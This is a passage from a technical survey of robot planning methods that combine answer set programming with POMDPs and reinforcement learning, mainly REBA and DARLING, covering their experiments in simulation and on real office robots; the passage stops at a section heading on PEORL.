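If one effect of an action can apply to several objects, the system divides its probability equally among them. For example, under a rule that a person picks up some block, two available blocks each get a probability of one half. This may predict people's choices poorly, because they often have a favourite, and the person who checks the rules has to notice the problem.

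Bankosegger and colleagues follow Ferreira and colleagues in using rules to determine the states and Q-learning to learn the values, but their rules describe types of states. A program contains an ordered list of patterns, such as "a tower of two blocks and a single block", each with its allowed actions. At every step, the system adds the current state to the program as facts, and the solver returns the first matching pattern. The learner chooses one of the pattern's actions, such as "put the single block on the tower", and the system picks a random concrete move that fits. With three blocks, there are 30 combinations of state and move, which the three patterns reduce to 10 combinations of pattern and action.

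The patterns have to include everything that matters for the goal. Suppose the goal is a tower with block 0 at the bottom, block 1 in the middle and block 2 on top. If block 1 is already on block 0, putting block 2 on the tower finishes the task. If block 0 is on block 1, the same action builds the wrong tower. Both cases match the pattern "a tower of two blocks and a single block", so the learner assigns the same value to the good move and the bad one. A modeler can avoid this by adding a condition about the goal to the pattern, but the learner then has more patterns to learn about.

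## Solving a small partially observable problem for each planned action

Each POMDP described so far covers a whole task, and Wang and colleagues' solver already struggled with one that had 48 states. A POMDP for a robot searching a building for a book would have far more, because the robot and the book can each be in any part of any room. *REBA* (Sridharan, Gelfond and colleagues, 2019) avoids this large POMDP by building a small one for each action of a plan.

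REBA keeps two descriptions of the same building, a coarse one made up of rooms and a fine one made up of grid cells. An ASP solver uses the coarse description to plan actions such as "go to the kitchen". For each planned action, REBA takes the relevant part of the fine description, adds measured probabilities and gives the resulting POMDP to a low-level planner. The robot follows the planner's policy, and REBA records the outcome as a new fact in the coarse description.

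### Rooms, objects and ranked defaults

The running example has four places (an office, a main library, an auxiliary library and a kitchen), a robot `rob1` and objects such as the textbook `tb1`. Sridharan and colleagues write the laws in AL<sub>d</sub>, a relative of the action language B. They extended it so that fluents can have values other than true and false and actions can have several possible outcomes. Some of the coarse laws are:

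```
move(R,P)  causes loc(R) = P
grasp(R,O) causes in_hand(R,O)
loc(O) = P if loc(R) = P, in_hand(R,O)
impossible grasp(R,O) if loc(R) = P1, loc(O) = P2, P1 != P2
```

Under the third law, an object in the robot's hand is at the robot's location. At this level, every action has one certain outcome and every fluent has a known value. Neither assumption holds for a real robot, but they keep planning fast, and the robot can replan when an action fails.

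The robot rarely knows where every book is, so the coarse description includes ranked defaults. Textbooks are usually in the main library. A textbook that is not there is usually in the auxiliary library, and one that someone has checked out is usually in the office. In CR-Prolog, an extension of ASP, the first two defaults look roughly like this:

```
loc(B,main_library,0) :- textbook(B), not ab(d1(B)).
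ab(d1(B)) :+ textbook(B).

loc(B,aux_library,0)  :- textbook(B), not ab(d2(B)).
ab(d2(B)) :- textbook(B), not ab(d1(B)).
ab(d2(B)) :+ textbook(B).
```

The atom `ab(d1(B))` means that default `d1` does not apply to book `B`. If nothing supports this atom, the program places the book in the main library and switches off `d2`. The lines with `:+` are consistency-restoring rules, which the solver may use only if the program has no answer set without them, and then it uses as few as possible.

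These defaults apply only to the initial state. The language BC also allows defaults about later states, but Sridharan and colleagues decided against using them because defaults that interfere with each other and have many exceptions are hard to write correctly.

### When the grid cells refine the rooms

In the fine description, a star marks the symbols that refer to cells. The relation `component(C,P)` states that cell `C` is part of room `P`:

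```
move*(R,C) causes loc*(R) = C
impossible move*(R,C2) if loc*(R) = C1, -next_to*(C1,C2)
loc(T) = P if component(C,P), loc*(T) = C
```

The last law is a bridge axiom that derives the room from the cell, so it maps states between the two levels.

A plan made with rooms is useful only if the robot can carry it out cell by cell. Sridharan and colleagues therefore define when a fine description is a refinement of a coarse one:

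- If we keep only the coarse symbols of a fine state, the result is always a possible coarse state.
- Every coarse state has at least one fine state that extends it.
- Take any coarse transition, such as a move from the office to the kitchen, and any two fine states that extend its start and its end. A path of actions that the robot can execute directly must lead from one to the other, and every state on the path must extend either the start or the end.

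The third condition means that the robot can get from any cell of the office to any cell of the kitchen without passing through another room. If a counter split the kitchen so that the robot could reach the far half only through the main library, that half would violate the condition, and the designer would have to describe the two halves as separate places.

The definition so far ignores sensing, but a robot also has to find out whether an action worked. The fine description therefore includes test actions, such as checking whether a book is in a given cell. The result of each test is a fluent with the value true, false or undetermined. One positive cell test is enough to observe that a book is in a room, while observing that it is not there requires a negative test for every cell. In a strong refinement, the path for each coarse transition must also end with observations that match the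 facts. Sridharan and colleagues prove this for their example by constructing a path in which the robot walks to the book's cell and tests it, or visits every cell of the room if the book is elsewhere. For a new building, the designer has to supply the cells and the bridge axioms and check the conditions again.

Other researchers define the relation between levels differently. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) maps the high-level theory to the low-level one in the situation calculus, an older logic of actions. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) proves that a `goto` action with the targets "near" and "far" is a complete abstraction of a low-level `move`. Sridharan and colleagues object that earlier work on such mappings assumed a bisimulation, in which each step at either level has a counterpart at the other, and that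 this assumption often fails for robots. Their own definition requires a path of fine steps for every coarse step, but not the reverse.

### Adding uncertainty

The refined laws still say that a move always succeeds. Randomization replaces each such law with one that lists the possible outcomes:

```
move*(R,C2) causes loc*(R) = {C : range(loc*(R),C)}
```

Here `range` holds for the robot's current cell and the cells next to it. The designer decides which laws need this treatment and which outcomes are possible.

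The robot estimates the probabilities in an initial training phase by repeating an action and counting the outcomes. If it tries ten times to move from cell 1 to cell 2, and it stays put once, arrives eight times and ends up in cell 3 once, the estimates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A more accurate sensor or a human observer has to record the robot's true position. The robot does not need to repeat the trials in every cell, because moves between neighbouring cells usually work equally well throughout a room. The robot also measures how long each test takes, and the designer can use these times to set the tests' costs.

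### Zooming to one action

Even with these probabilities, a POMDP for the whole building would be too large. In a building with nine rooms of four cells each, the robot and a book can be in $36 \times 36$ combinations of cells, and the robot can also be holding the book in any of the 36 cells, which makes 1,332 states. According to Sridharan and colleagues, the best solvers of the time could handle at most a few hundred states when both movement and sensing are unreliable.

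Zooming keeps only the objects and places that matter for one coarse transition. A constant is relevant in any of these cases:

- It occurs in the action itself.
- It occurs in a fluent whose value the transition changes.
- It occurs in the current value of a fluent that a precondition of the action mentions.

For `grasp(rob1,tb1)` in the main library, REBA takes the robot and the book from the action, and the main library from the precondition that both must be in the same place. It then restricts the fine description to these constants and the cells of that room. If the room has four cells, this leaves 16 states with the book in one of the cells and 4 with the book in the robot's hand.

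The relevant constants for `move(rob1,kitchen)` from the office are the robot and the two rooms. If the robot is carrying a textbook, the book is also relevant because it moves with the robot. If the laws also include the colour of each robot and a rule that a broken robot cannot move, the zoomed description keeps the fluent `broken(rob1)` and drops the colour. REBA does all this automatically once the designer has written the two descriptions.

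### Building the POMDP from answer sets

Sridharan and colleagues work through the construction for `grasp(rob1,tb1)` in a room with two cells. To find the states, REBA gives the solver the zoomed laws and a rule for each fluent requiring it to have one of its possible values. There are eight combinations of the robot's cell, the book's cell and whether the book is in the robot's hand. The laws exclude the two in which the robot holds a book that is in the other cell, so the solver returns six states. REBA then adds a terminal state.

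The same answer sets contain the possible test results, which become the POMDP's observations. The example has seven: robot found or not, book found or not, book in hand or not, and "none" for actions that provide no information. The nine actions are two moves, the grasp, five tests and `finish`, which ends the attempt.

For each state, REBA then runs a program with a single time step, in which the solver chooses the action. The answer sets contain every next state that a physical action can lead to. A second program finds the possible results of the tests. If the robot and the book are in different cells, no answer set contains a successful grasp, so the POMDP gives that outcome a probability of 0 without any measurement. If they are in the same cell, the solver finds two outcomes, and their probabilities come from the measured success rate of 0.95.

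`finish` earns a reward of 100 if the robot has achieved the planned action and −100 otherwise, and every other action earns −1. However, in the example file printed in the article, `finish` earns 100 only if the robot holds the book in cell 1, although holding it in cell 0 also satisfies the goal.

In this example a move succeeds with probability 0.85 and a test is right with probability 0.95. Suppose the robot knows it is in cell 0, and the book is equally likely to be in either cell. The robot tests cell 0 and does not find the book, which raises the probability of cell 1 to 0.95. It moves there and tries to grasp the book. The probability that it holds the book is then about 0.77, so if finishing while holding the book earns 100 in either cell, `finish` has an expected reward of about 55. Checking its hand first costs 1. A positive result raises the probability to about 0.98 and the expected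 reward of `finish` to about 97, so the check is worthwhile.

The POMDP has no state in which the book is outside the room. If the robot tests cell 0 and then cell 1 and finds nothing in either, the belief returns to 0.5 for each cell, as if one of the tests had been wrong. Under these rewards, searching more always has a higher expected value than giving up, so REBA needs a limit from outside the POMDP. If no state has reached a high probability after several steps, REBA treats the action as failed and converts the negative tests of all the cells into the observation that the book is not in the room.

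### The control loop

REBA connects the two levels as follows:

1. The ASP solver computes a shortest plan from the coarse laws, the defaults and the history, which is a record of past actions and observations.
2. For the next action in the plan, the solver checks that the action is still possible and computes the coarse state that should result.
3. REBA zooms, builds the POMDP and solves it with an approximate solver. It can also reuse a stored POMDP, since looking for a different book in the same room changes only some of the numbers.
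4. The robot follows the policy and updates its belief after each step, until the policy selects `finish` or the attempt fails.
5. The bridge axioms and the rules for observations turn the results for cells into facts about rooms, and REBA adds these to the history.
6. If the coarse state is the expected one, REBA continues with the next action. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

If the solver finds no plan in step 1, the robot reports that it cannot reach the goal. In step 5, a statement with a probability above about 0.9 enters the history as certain, so a wrong belief can cause errors in later planning.

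### The missing textbook

Suppose the robot is in the office and has to bring the textbook `tb1` there. It has no information about the book, so default `d1` places it in the main library, and the solver returns this plan:

```
move(rob1,main_library), grasp(rob1,tb1),
move(rob1,office), putdown(rob1,tb1)
```

The first action succeeds. For the second, REBA builds a POMDP with the cells of the main library. The robot searches all of them without finding the book, and REBA records that `tb1` was not in the main library at step 2.

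This observation contradicts the program. Default `d1` puts the book in the main library at step 0, and the inertia rule keeps it there at steps 1 and 2. A constraint forbids any difference between what the program predicts and what the robot observes, so an ordinary ASP program would have no answer set and the robot would have no plan. In the closed-door example in the first section, by contrast, the added fact `-open(d,0)` was about the initial state and blocked the default directly.

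Here the solver applies the consistency-restoring rule for `d1`. Once `ab(d1(tb1))` holds, nothing switches off `d2` any more, and the program concludes that the book was in the auxiliary library from the start. The robot has thus revised its belief about a time before it began to search. More observations lead to further revisions:

| Places where the robot has failed to find the book | Defaults that no longer apply | Where the program now places the book |
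|---|---|---|
| none | none | main library |
| main library | `d1` | auxiliary library |
| main and auxiliary library | `d1`, `d2` | office |
| both libraries and the office | `d1`, `d2`, `d3` | kitchen |

The last row follows by elimination, since the example has only four places. With more rooms, there would be one answer set for each remaining room. The solver would then look for a plan that works in at least one of those answer sets, which is an optimistic plan as Son and colleagues define it.

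The new plan sends the robot to the auxiliary library, where it finds the book and takes it back to the office. The goal is for the book to be in the office, and the solver could satisfy it without any actions by suspending both `d1` and `d2` and assuming the book had been there all along. A constraint in the planning program is meant to prevent this by limiting the number of suspended defaults to what the history requires.

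The ranking contains no probabilities, so the planner can't use it to weigh how likely the book is to be in each place against how long each search takes. Suppose the book is in the main library with probability 0.55 and in the auxiliary library with probability 0.45, and that a search takes 10 minutes in the main library and 2 minutes in the auxiliary library. Starting with the main library takes 10.9 minutes on average, and starting with the auxiliary library takes 7.5. REBA starts with the main library because `d1` comes first.

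### Experiments in simulation

Sridharan and colleagues compared REBA with a planner that built one POMDP from the fine description of the whole domain. The robot knew its own position but not the object's, and it had to find the object and move it to a given place. Each room had four cells, the domain had up to about 35 cells, and each data point came from 1,000 trials. As the number of cells grew, the POMDP-only planner could no longer compute good policies in the time available. Even with up to 50 actions allowed, it succeeded less often than REBA, and it needed more actions. With the POMDP-only planner, a single false sighting could also send the robot to the wrong part of the building, while REBA kept it in the relevant room.

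The simulator generated movements and observations from the same statistics that the planners used, so the probabilities in the POMDPs were correct. On a real robot, those probabilities could be inaccurate.

A second comparison tested whether defaults could be expressed as probabilities in the initial belief instead of as rules, as CORPP, described in the previous section, does with similar knowledge. Sridharan and colleagues gave a POMDP-only planner probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 for its defaults. Higher values led to more successes and fewer actions when every object was in its default place, and had the opposite effect when none was. When the probability matched the true frequency, the planner came close to REBA's success rate. The experiment therefore shows that a rule avoids the harm of an inaccurate probability, but not that it is better than an accurate one. Sridharan and colleagues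 argue that accurate values take a lot of effort to obtain and may change over time.

The researchers also ran REBA without its defaults, so that the robot searched the nearest room first. Over 10,000 trials per data point, it needed significantly more actions than with defaults. In a separate test with up to about 100 rooms and 80 objects, a program that contained only the knowledge relevant to the goal planned in a small fraction of the time the full program needed. The advantage remained when they added a random 20% of the other rooms and objects.

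### Experiments on robots

The first robot worked on two floors of a computer science building, one of them with 15 rooms. It used a camera and a laser range finder. It asked a person to put the object in its gripper, so the trials did not test grasping. In 15 paired trials, each pair with the same target, starting point and object locations, the POMDP-only planner took 1.64 times as long as REBA on average (p = 0.0023). In 15 paired trials with a smaller robot in another building, with three rooms, the POMDP-only planner took 2.3 times as long.

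For the robot trials, Sridharan and colleagues used a hierarchical POMDP from their earlier work as the baseline, because a single large POMDP would have been too slow. The hierarchical POMDP already splits the problem into levels, so the two ratios probably understate REBA's advantage over a single POMDP. The trials also did not separate the benefit of zooming from that of the defaults, since no robot ran REBA without the defaults.

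One trial shows that consistency-restoring rules can explain more than a misplaced object. The small robot had to fetch a bag of crisps. It went to the kitchen, asked for the bag and returned, but the person reported that it had brought chocolates. It concluded that someone in the kitchen had given it the wrong bag, and went back for the right one. The robot can reach such an explanation only if the designer has included that kind of human error in the rules.

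The tests used one robot in a building where the probabilities did not change. Sridharan and colleagues name teams of robots and changing environments as open problems.

### Later work by the same group

Sridharan's group has since applied the two-level description to ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with partners it has never worked with. *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) combines ASP rules with learned models of the other agents' behaviour. In one of its test problems, the ad hoc agent and two other guards defend a fort against three attackers.

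*Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025) is the most recent version. Its agents help a simulated person with household tasks such as making breakfast, without communicating. With one agent and one person, the household has about $10^{25}$ possible states. The coarse description contains the kitchen, and the fine one contains the kitchen table, counter and refrigerator. Bridge axioms and zooming work as in REBA, but every agent receives the current state at each step, and ASP does all the planning and diagnosis.

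Two learned components supplement the rules. Small decision trees, built from 1,000 recorded examples, predict what each partner will do next, and the planner treats these predictions as events that will happen. A language model, GPT-4o mini, proposes which household tasks will come next. A separate program checks the proposals against past routines, and the ASP planner plans for the current task and the next one together. For example, an agent that goes to the bedroom for a board game can pick up wine from the cellar on the way.

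Dodampegama and Sridharan tested this on 100 daily routines. The team needed 1.1 times as many steps without the predictions as with the full system, 1.3 times as many without the language model, and 1.4 times as many without either. When the language model chose the individual actions, the team needed 1.5 times as many steps, even though the researchers corrected up to three of its errors per trial. In a separate test on 20 routines, removing both the checking program and the more elaborate prompts raised the number of steps by 21%. Keeping the checking program but using a plain prompt raised it by 5%.

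The simulated person also followed an ASP program, so the decision trees predicted a partner more regular than a real human. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so its poor results as a planner are weak evidence about current models. Sridharan (2026) still argues in *Lessons from the Past for the Future of Robotics* that language models and other foundation models predict well in clearly defined tasks but make arbitrary decisions in truly new situations. The household experiments did not test this, because the routines came from predefined sequences.

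## Merging many plans into a set of allowed actions

REBA follows one shortest plan at a time and replaces it only when an action fails, so a plan that works but takes too long stays in use. DARLING (Domain Approximation for Reinforcement LearnING), which Leonetti and colleagues built for their office robots, keeps many plans. It merges them into a partial policy, and a learner finds from experience which of the allowed actions are best.

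### Precursors

Learning inside a partial program predates using a planner to write the program. Parr and Russell introduced hierarchies of abstract machines (HAMs) in the late 1990s in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*. A HAM consists of small state machines. Each can execute an action, call another machine, stop, or reach a choice state, where the program lists several ways to continue and a learner picks one. Their example was a maze of hallways with about 3,600 states. The learner chose a direction at each intersection and one of four strategies at each obstacle, and the program determined everything between those choices. Two of the strategies backed away from the obstacle and two followed the wall.

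Parr and Russell proved that a HAM and an MDP together form a new MDP, whose best policy is the best one that the HAM permits. Their learner stored values only for choice states and credited each choice with all the reward collected until the next one. It took 270,000 steps to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9 million.

A person had to write those machines, and planners gradually took over the job. In *RL-TOPS* (Ryan and Pendrith, 1998), the robot learned simple behaviours that it could reuse in other tasks, but the planner supplied only one plan, so the robot could not learn to choose between plans. In *Using Abstract Models of Behaviours to Automatically Generate Reinforcement Learning Hierarchies* (Ryan, 2002), the planner built a tree of all the behaviours that could lead to the goal. Several could apply in the same state, and the robot learned which one to run as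 well as how to run it. However, the tree contained only the plans with the fewest steps, so the system could never learn that a plan with more steps was faster.

Leonetti, Iocchi and Ramamoorthy (2011), in *Learning Finite State Controllers from Simulation*, used simulation instead of a planner. An agent moved almost at random through a simplified grid 1,000 times, and they kept the action sequences that reached the goal within twice the shortest possible distance. They merged these sequences into a state machine and left its open choices for the agent to learn in the real grid. Leonetti, Iocchi and Patrizi (2012), in *Automatic generation and learning of finite-state controllers*, then derived the state machine from an incomplete description of the domain, using linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe what must hold at later points in time. DARLING replaced the temporal logic with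 ASP, which could handle much larger domains and express defaults.

### Generating the plans

Leonetti and colleagues explain DARLING with a 20 by 20 grid. The agent starts at the bottom edge, in square (10,0), and has to reach square (10,10), ten squares north. One wall runs along the west side of its column from row 1 to row 9, and another runs east above row 9. A door stands where the two walls would meet, directly below the goal. The rules include the walls and a default that the door is open, but no probabilities or costs.

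The ASP solver first finds the length $l$ of the shortest plans. It then returns every plan with at most $L = \mu l$ actions, where the designer chooses $\mu \geq 1$. Leonetti and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1.5 in all their experiments. Longer plans matter because the plan with the fewest actions may take more time or resources than a longer one.

In the grid, the only shortest plan is ten moves north through the door, so the limit is 15. Detours add moves in pairs, so no plan has 11 moves, but 71 plans have 12. One of these goes around the western wall, with one move west, ten north and one east. The other 70 go through the door with two extra moves. A third route, around the far end of the eastern wall, takes 28 moves, so it is too long to include.

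### Discarding redundant plans

Many of the longer plans contain pointless actions, such as a step to the side and straight back. The learner would eventually stop choosing them, but on a real robot each trial takes time. DARLING therefore calls a plan redundant if someone could cut one unbroken run of actions out of it and be left with a valid plan, and it tries to discard all such plans. Designers can also prevent some of them in advance. For example, this constraint forbids the agent to be in the same square twice:

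```
:- pos(X,Y,I1), pos(X,Y,I2), I2 > I1.
```

The filter checks whether a shortened plan is valid by looking it up in the solver's list of all shorter plans, so it does not need to call the solver again. Suppose each letter stands for an action, the shortest plan is `aaaa`, and the filter has also accepted `aabaca` and is now checking `aaabdca`. An exhaustive check tries removing each single action, then each pair of neighbouring actions, then each run of three. On the 17th attempt it removes `bdc` and finds `aaaa`.

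DARLING's own filter tests fewer runs. It first discards any plan that returns to an earlier state. For each remaining plan, it finds the accepted plan with the longest matching beginning. Here that plan is `aaaa`, which matches the first three actions, so the new plan first differs at its fourth action, `b`. The filter then tries removing only runs that contain `b`, in the order `b`, `ab`, `bd`, `aab`, `abd` and `bdc`, and finds `aaaa` on the sixth attempt.

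Leonetti and colleagues prove that the shortcut discards only redundant plans, but not that it finds every redundant plan. In 1,000 trials on a 50 by 50 grid, where the agent could also perform the useless action of changing a square's colour, the shortcut accepted exactly the same plans as the exhaustive check and took 2.21 seconds on average instead of 3.93. They write that, on the office robot, a response time of 10 seconds instead of 20 often decided whether a person stayed or walked away.

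The definition of redundancy does not cover every detour. Suppose a plan steps east, goes three squares north, steps back west and continues to the door. Any run of consecutive actions that includes both sidesteps also includes the three moves north, and without those the agent would stop short of the goal. The plan is therefore not redundant, although it is two moves longer than necessary. Such plans are useful when the direct path is harder to travel than modeled, for instance because the squares in the next column are easier to cross.

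### Merging the plans and learning

DARLING merges the remaining plans into a partial policy. Let $\Pi(L)$ be the set of plans that pass the filter. Each plan $p$ is a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a symbolic state and the action taken in it. The partial policy is

$$\pi_L(s) = \{\, a \mid \text{some } p \in \Pi(L) \text{ contains the pair } \langle o(s), a \rangle \,\}$$

In the low-level state $s$, the learner may therefore choose any action that at least one plan takes in the corresponding symbolic state $o(s)$. For this to work, every action that the rules permit must also be possible in the real environment. If $A(s_m)$ is the set of actions that the rules permit in the symbolic state $s_m$, and $A(s)$ the set of actions possible in $s$, the condition is

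$$a \in A(s_m) \;\Rightarrow\; a \in A(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } o(s) = s_m$$

The reduced MDP allows only the actions $\pi_L(s)$ in each state but keeps the transition probabilities and rewards of the real environment. An inaccurate model can therefore remove a good action, but it cannot distort the learner's estimates for the actions that remain. Leonetti and colleagues show that an action remains if its value in the model is close enough to the best value, and that an optimistic model without probabilities is sufficient for this.

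In the grid, the partial policy leaves 53 of the 400 squares reachable and 106 of the 1,526 possible pairs of square and move. The reachable squares are a 30-square strip, three columns wide, that leads up to the door; a 22-square strip, two columns wide, that runs up the far side of the western wall; and the goal. The agent has an average of two moves per square, down from almost four.

Merging also creates new combinations of moves. Some plans step east from square (10,1), and others step west from (11,1) on their way back. The partial policy allows both moves, so the learner can walk back and forth between the two squares, although the filter discarded every plan that does so. The learner has to find out from the penalty for each move that walking back and forth achieves nothing.

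The learner uses Sarsa(λ), a version of SARSA that also applies each correction to recent earlier steps, multiplying the weight by λ = 0.9 for each step back. It explores with the ε-greedy method (ε = 0.2), but its random moves also come only from the partial policy.

Sometimes an action leads to a state that no plan contains, so the partial policy has no action for it. In the grid, this happens when the agent reaches the door and finds it closed, because every plan assumed that it was open. The solver then computes new plans from the current state, and DARLING adds their actions to the partial policy:

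$$\pi_L(s) = \pi'_L(s) \cup \pi''_L(s)$$

Here $\pi'_L$ is the old partial policy and $\pi''_L$ is the new one. The reduced MDP only grows, and the learner keeps the values it has already learned.

### The grid experiment

Leonetti and colleagues compared three agents in the grid and in the simulated building, and two of them on the office robot. The planning-only agent executes one of the shortest plans, chosen at random, and replans if that plan fails. The plain learner uses Sarsa(λ) without rules. The DARLING agent combines the planner's rules with the learner's settings.

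Each move in the grid cost 1, 2.65 or 4, depending on the square, with the highest costs along the wall. The rules did not include these costs. The probability that the door was closed fell steadily from 1 in the first episode to 0 over 600 episodes. The researchers set the costs so that going west around the wall was best until episode 200 and trying the door was best afterwards. They ran 500 trials of 800 episodes each.

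Over the first five episodes, the DARLING agent received an average reward of about −100 per episode, and the plain learner about −2,250. The plain learner had to search the entire grid for the goal, whereas the rules had given the DARLING agent a correct map of the walls. Most of the early difference therefore comes from that map. The plain learner still lost more reward after learning the best route, because its random moves could take it far from it.

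The restriction also made the values easier to learn. Most of the agents used tile coding, which saves memory by letting neighbouring squares share values. The smallest of the five representations tested had 64 entries, compared with 1,200 in a full table. The DARLING agent could learn the task with it, but the plain learner could not. Even for the DARLING agent, squares on opposite sides of the wall affected each other's values, so with the standard tile coding it settled on a route slightly worse than the best one. With a full table it found the best route but learned more slowly.

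The planning-only agent always went to the door first, so its reward rose steadily as the door opened more often. Leonetti and colleagues also tried a planner that remembered its last $n$ observations of the door and assumed whichever state was more common. No value of $n$ between 1 and 500 made it better than the ordinary planner while the door was changing. With $n = 1$, the agent found the door closed in the first episode and then always went west, so it never saw the door again. With $n = 500$, it assumed the door was open until it had made 500 observations. By then the door would have been closed in about 58% of them, so the agent began to avoid the door just when it was open more than 80% of the time.

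Changing the memory length cannot fix this, because the planner compares only how likely outcomes are, not how good or bad they are. At episode 200 the door was still closed about two times in three, but trying it had become as good as going around. A learner can discover this because its estimates include both the loss when the door is closed and the gain when it is open.

### Why the restriction helped the agent notice changes

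The DARLING agent switched to the door at around episode 400, about 200 episodes after the door became the better choice. The plain learner was still going west at episode 800, although the door had been open all the time since episode 600.

By then the plain learner had learned to go south from every square of the column between the start and the door, because the way around the wall began at the bottom. If a random move took it one square north, it usually went south again on the next move. To reach the door, it would have needed about eight random moves north in a row. The wall blocks the move west in these squares, so each random move north had a 1 in 15 chance, and eight in a row had a chance of about 4 in 10 billion.

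The partial policy excludes the move south in these squares because no plan that passes the filter goes back towards the start. In the start square, the agent can go north, east or west. With ε = 0.2, it has a 2 in 15 chance of making a random move north or east, and either one takes it into the strip that leads to the door. From there, every allowed move goes north or sideways within the strip, so the agent reaches the door in that episode. It therefore tries the door about once every seven or eight episodes, even while it estimates that going west is better.

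The planner thus turns a single random move into a complete trial of another route, but only if that route is already in the partial policy. If the far end of the eastern wall had become the best way to the goal, a random move at the start could not have taken the agent there, because no plan from the start used that route.

### The simulated building

The second experiment took place in the simulated office building from the first section. The robot started in a room in front of the door `b1` and had to reach another room, which had the doors `a1`, `a2` and `a3`. It could approach a door, ask for it to be opened, and go through it. The reward was minus the number of seconds each action took, and an episode ended after five minutes. The doors changed twice:

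| Phase | Open doors on the robot's possible routes |
|---|---|
| Episodes 1–200 | `a1`, `b1`, `b2` |
| Episodes 201–400 | `a2`, `b1`, `b2` |
| From episode 401 | `a2`, `a3`, `b1`, `b2`, `b3` |

The robot did not know at the start that `a1` was open, so its shortest plans had four actions: go through `b1`, approach `a1` or `a2`, ask for the door to be opened, and go through. The fastest route in the first phase led through `b2`. Its plan had six actions because the robot first had to approach `b2` and ask for it to be opened. Six is 1.5 times four, so the route was just short enough to be included in the partial policy. A system limited to shortest plans, such as Ryan's, would have excluded it.

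In ten runs of about 14 hours each, the DARLING agent found the fastest route in every phase. The plain learner had not finished even the first phase after 48 hours.

The agent adapted quickly to the first change because the door it had been using was now closed and its trips took longer. The second change was harder to notice because the old route still worked as before, and the agent could discover only through a random choice that `b3` and `a3` now offered a faster one. The number of episodes this took varied between runs, but the agent always found the new route before the phase ended.

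In the later phases, as in the first, one of the planning-only agent's two shortest plans always failed, while the other now took about 64 seconds. With each failure counted as the five-minute limit, the agent averaged about 197 seconds in the first phase and 182 afterwards. A longer limit would have raised both averages.

### The office robot

In the third experiment, a real robot worked in the same building for about two weeks, three to five hours a day. It had one navigation task and two tasks that required finding a particular person. It could search a room by asking whether the person was there, which took up to 60 seconds, or ask someone it had found where the person was. People answered by clicking a button on the robot's screen. Its rules listed seven people. The four faculty and staff members were assumed to be in their own offices or the lab, and the three students in the lab.

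The planning-only agent ran for three days and the DARLING agent for ten. Leonetti and colleagues did not run the plain learner on the robot, because it had already failed in the simulated building and the robot's tasks had more states and actions. An episode ended after 15 minutes.

| Task | Planning-only agent | DARLING agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a room with two doors | Chose a door at random; if it was closed and nobody helped, the robot waited there until the time limit | Never reached the time limit |
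| Find person A | Just under 10 minutes on average; reached the time limit twice | About 2 minutes, after about 40 episodes of learning |
| Find person B | Failed in most episodes | About 2 minutes, after about 60 episodes of learning |

In the navigation task, the route through door `a2` took about a minute when the door was open, and the route through `a1` took 1.5 to 2 minutes. The DARLING agent initially estimated one second for each route, so it tried both. From episode 19 it preferred `a2`. Around episode 37 it began to find `a2` closed more often, and its time estimate for that route rose until it exceeded the estimate for `a1`. The agent then switched to `a1`.

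To find person A, the planning-only agent always went to the lab first and asked the people there. The students answered eagerly at first but soon ignored the robot, and it did not change its plans. The DARLING agent learned to go straight to person A's office, where he usually was. Person B was often out or had his door closed, so a robot that went to his office mostly waited in vain. The DARLING agent learned to go to person A's office and ask him about person B. The rules allowed this plan but did not include the fact that person A was reliably at his desk, which made the plan a good one.

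The two agents ran on different days, and nobody controlled which doors were open or who was willing to help. These conditions may explain some of the difference between the agents. They are less likely to explain the difference on the task with person B, where one agent mostly failed and the other usually needed about two minutes. The experiment cannot show how much faster DARLING learned than a plain learner would have on the real robot.

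The number of plans generally grows exponentially with the length of the shortest plan, so the researchers stopped the solver after 10 seconds to keep the robot responsive. The partial policy then contained only the plans found by then, and the designer could not control which ones were missing.

### Later variants

One way to avoid listing every plan is to use a partial-order plan, which fixes a set of actions but leaves the order of some of them open. *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2019) uses such plans to restrict which options a learner can choose. In one example, a robot has to bring both coffee and mail to an office, and the better order for collecting them depends on where it starts. The plan requires the robot to collect both items before the delivery but allows either to come first. A state machine tracks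 the completed actions, and the learner may choose only options that advance the plan. At the start the robot can fetch either item, and once it has the coffee it can only go for the mail.

Illanes and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds and in a farm simulation with continuous movement. Their baselines had the same pretrained options and rewards but could choose any option at any time, so the comparison isolates the effect of the restriction. The restricted learner found good policies for new tasks in far fewer training steps. But every ordering of a partial-order plan contains the same actions, so a single plan cannot offer the choice between two doors, which was the choice that mattered most in DARLING's experiments.

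The rules of Veronese and colleagues also list actions for a learner, but each rule maps the current state directly to an action. People can write these rules, or the system can obtain them from a learner that has already solved small versions of the task. The system doesn't have to generate plans, but it also doesn't check that a sequence of actions leads from the current state to the goal. A rule lists an action only because it is usually useful in such a state.

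## Learning a skill for each planned action

DARLING's robot could already approach a door and go through it, and only had to learn which door to choose. Often nobody has programmed such actions, so the system has to learn them too. Each system below turns a planned action into an option and trains the option's policy by reinforcement learning. Some also return the learned values to the planner, so that experience changes the next plan.

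### PEORL: from a plan to options

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2018), in *PEORL*, modified the 20 by 20 grid from the DARLING experiments. The agent has to reach square (9,10), which it can enter only through a door at (9,9). It must activate the door and then push it open. With shortened names, and with `R` for the row and `C` for the column, some of the laws in the action language BC look roughly like this:

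```
activate causes active     if at(9,9), ~active
push     causes open       if at(9,9), active
east     causes at(R,C+1)  if at(R,C)
nonexecutable east         if at(9,9), ~open
```

PEORL plans with clingcon, an ASP solver that also handles arithmetic constraints. For an agent at (9,8), clingcon returns the plan `east`, `activate`, `push`, `east`. Each step of the plan leads from a symbolic state $s$ to a symbolic state $s'$, and PEORL turns it into an option that can start only in $s$ and stops when it reaches $s'$.

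The law for `activate` gives the result of the action but not the movements that produce it. The agent has to choose a force between 0 and 60 to grab the doorknob, then turn it one way or the other. Only the whole numbers from 20 to 39 work, and each failure brings a penalty of 10. Pushing the door also requires a suitable force. The learner searches for these values only at the door and only when the plan calls for them.

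### How learned values reach the planner

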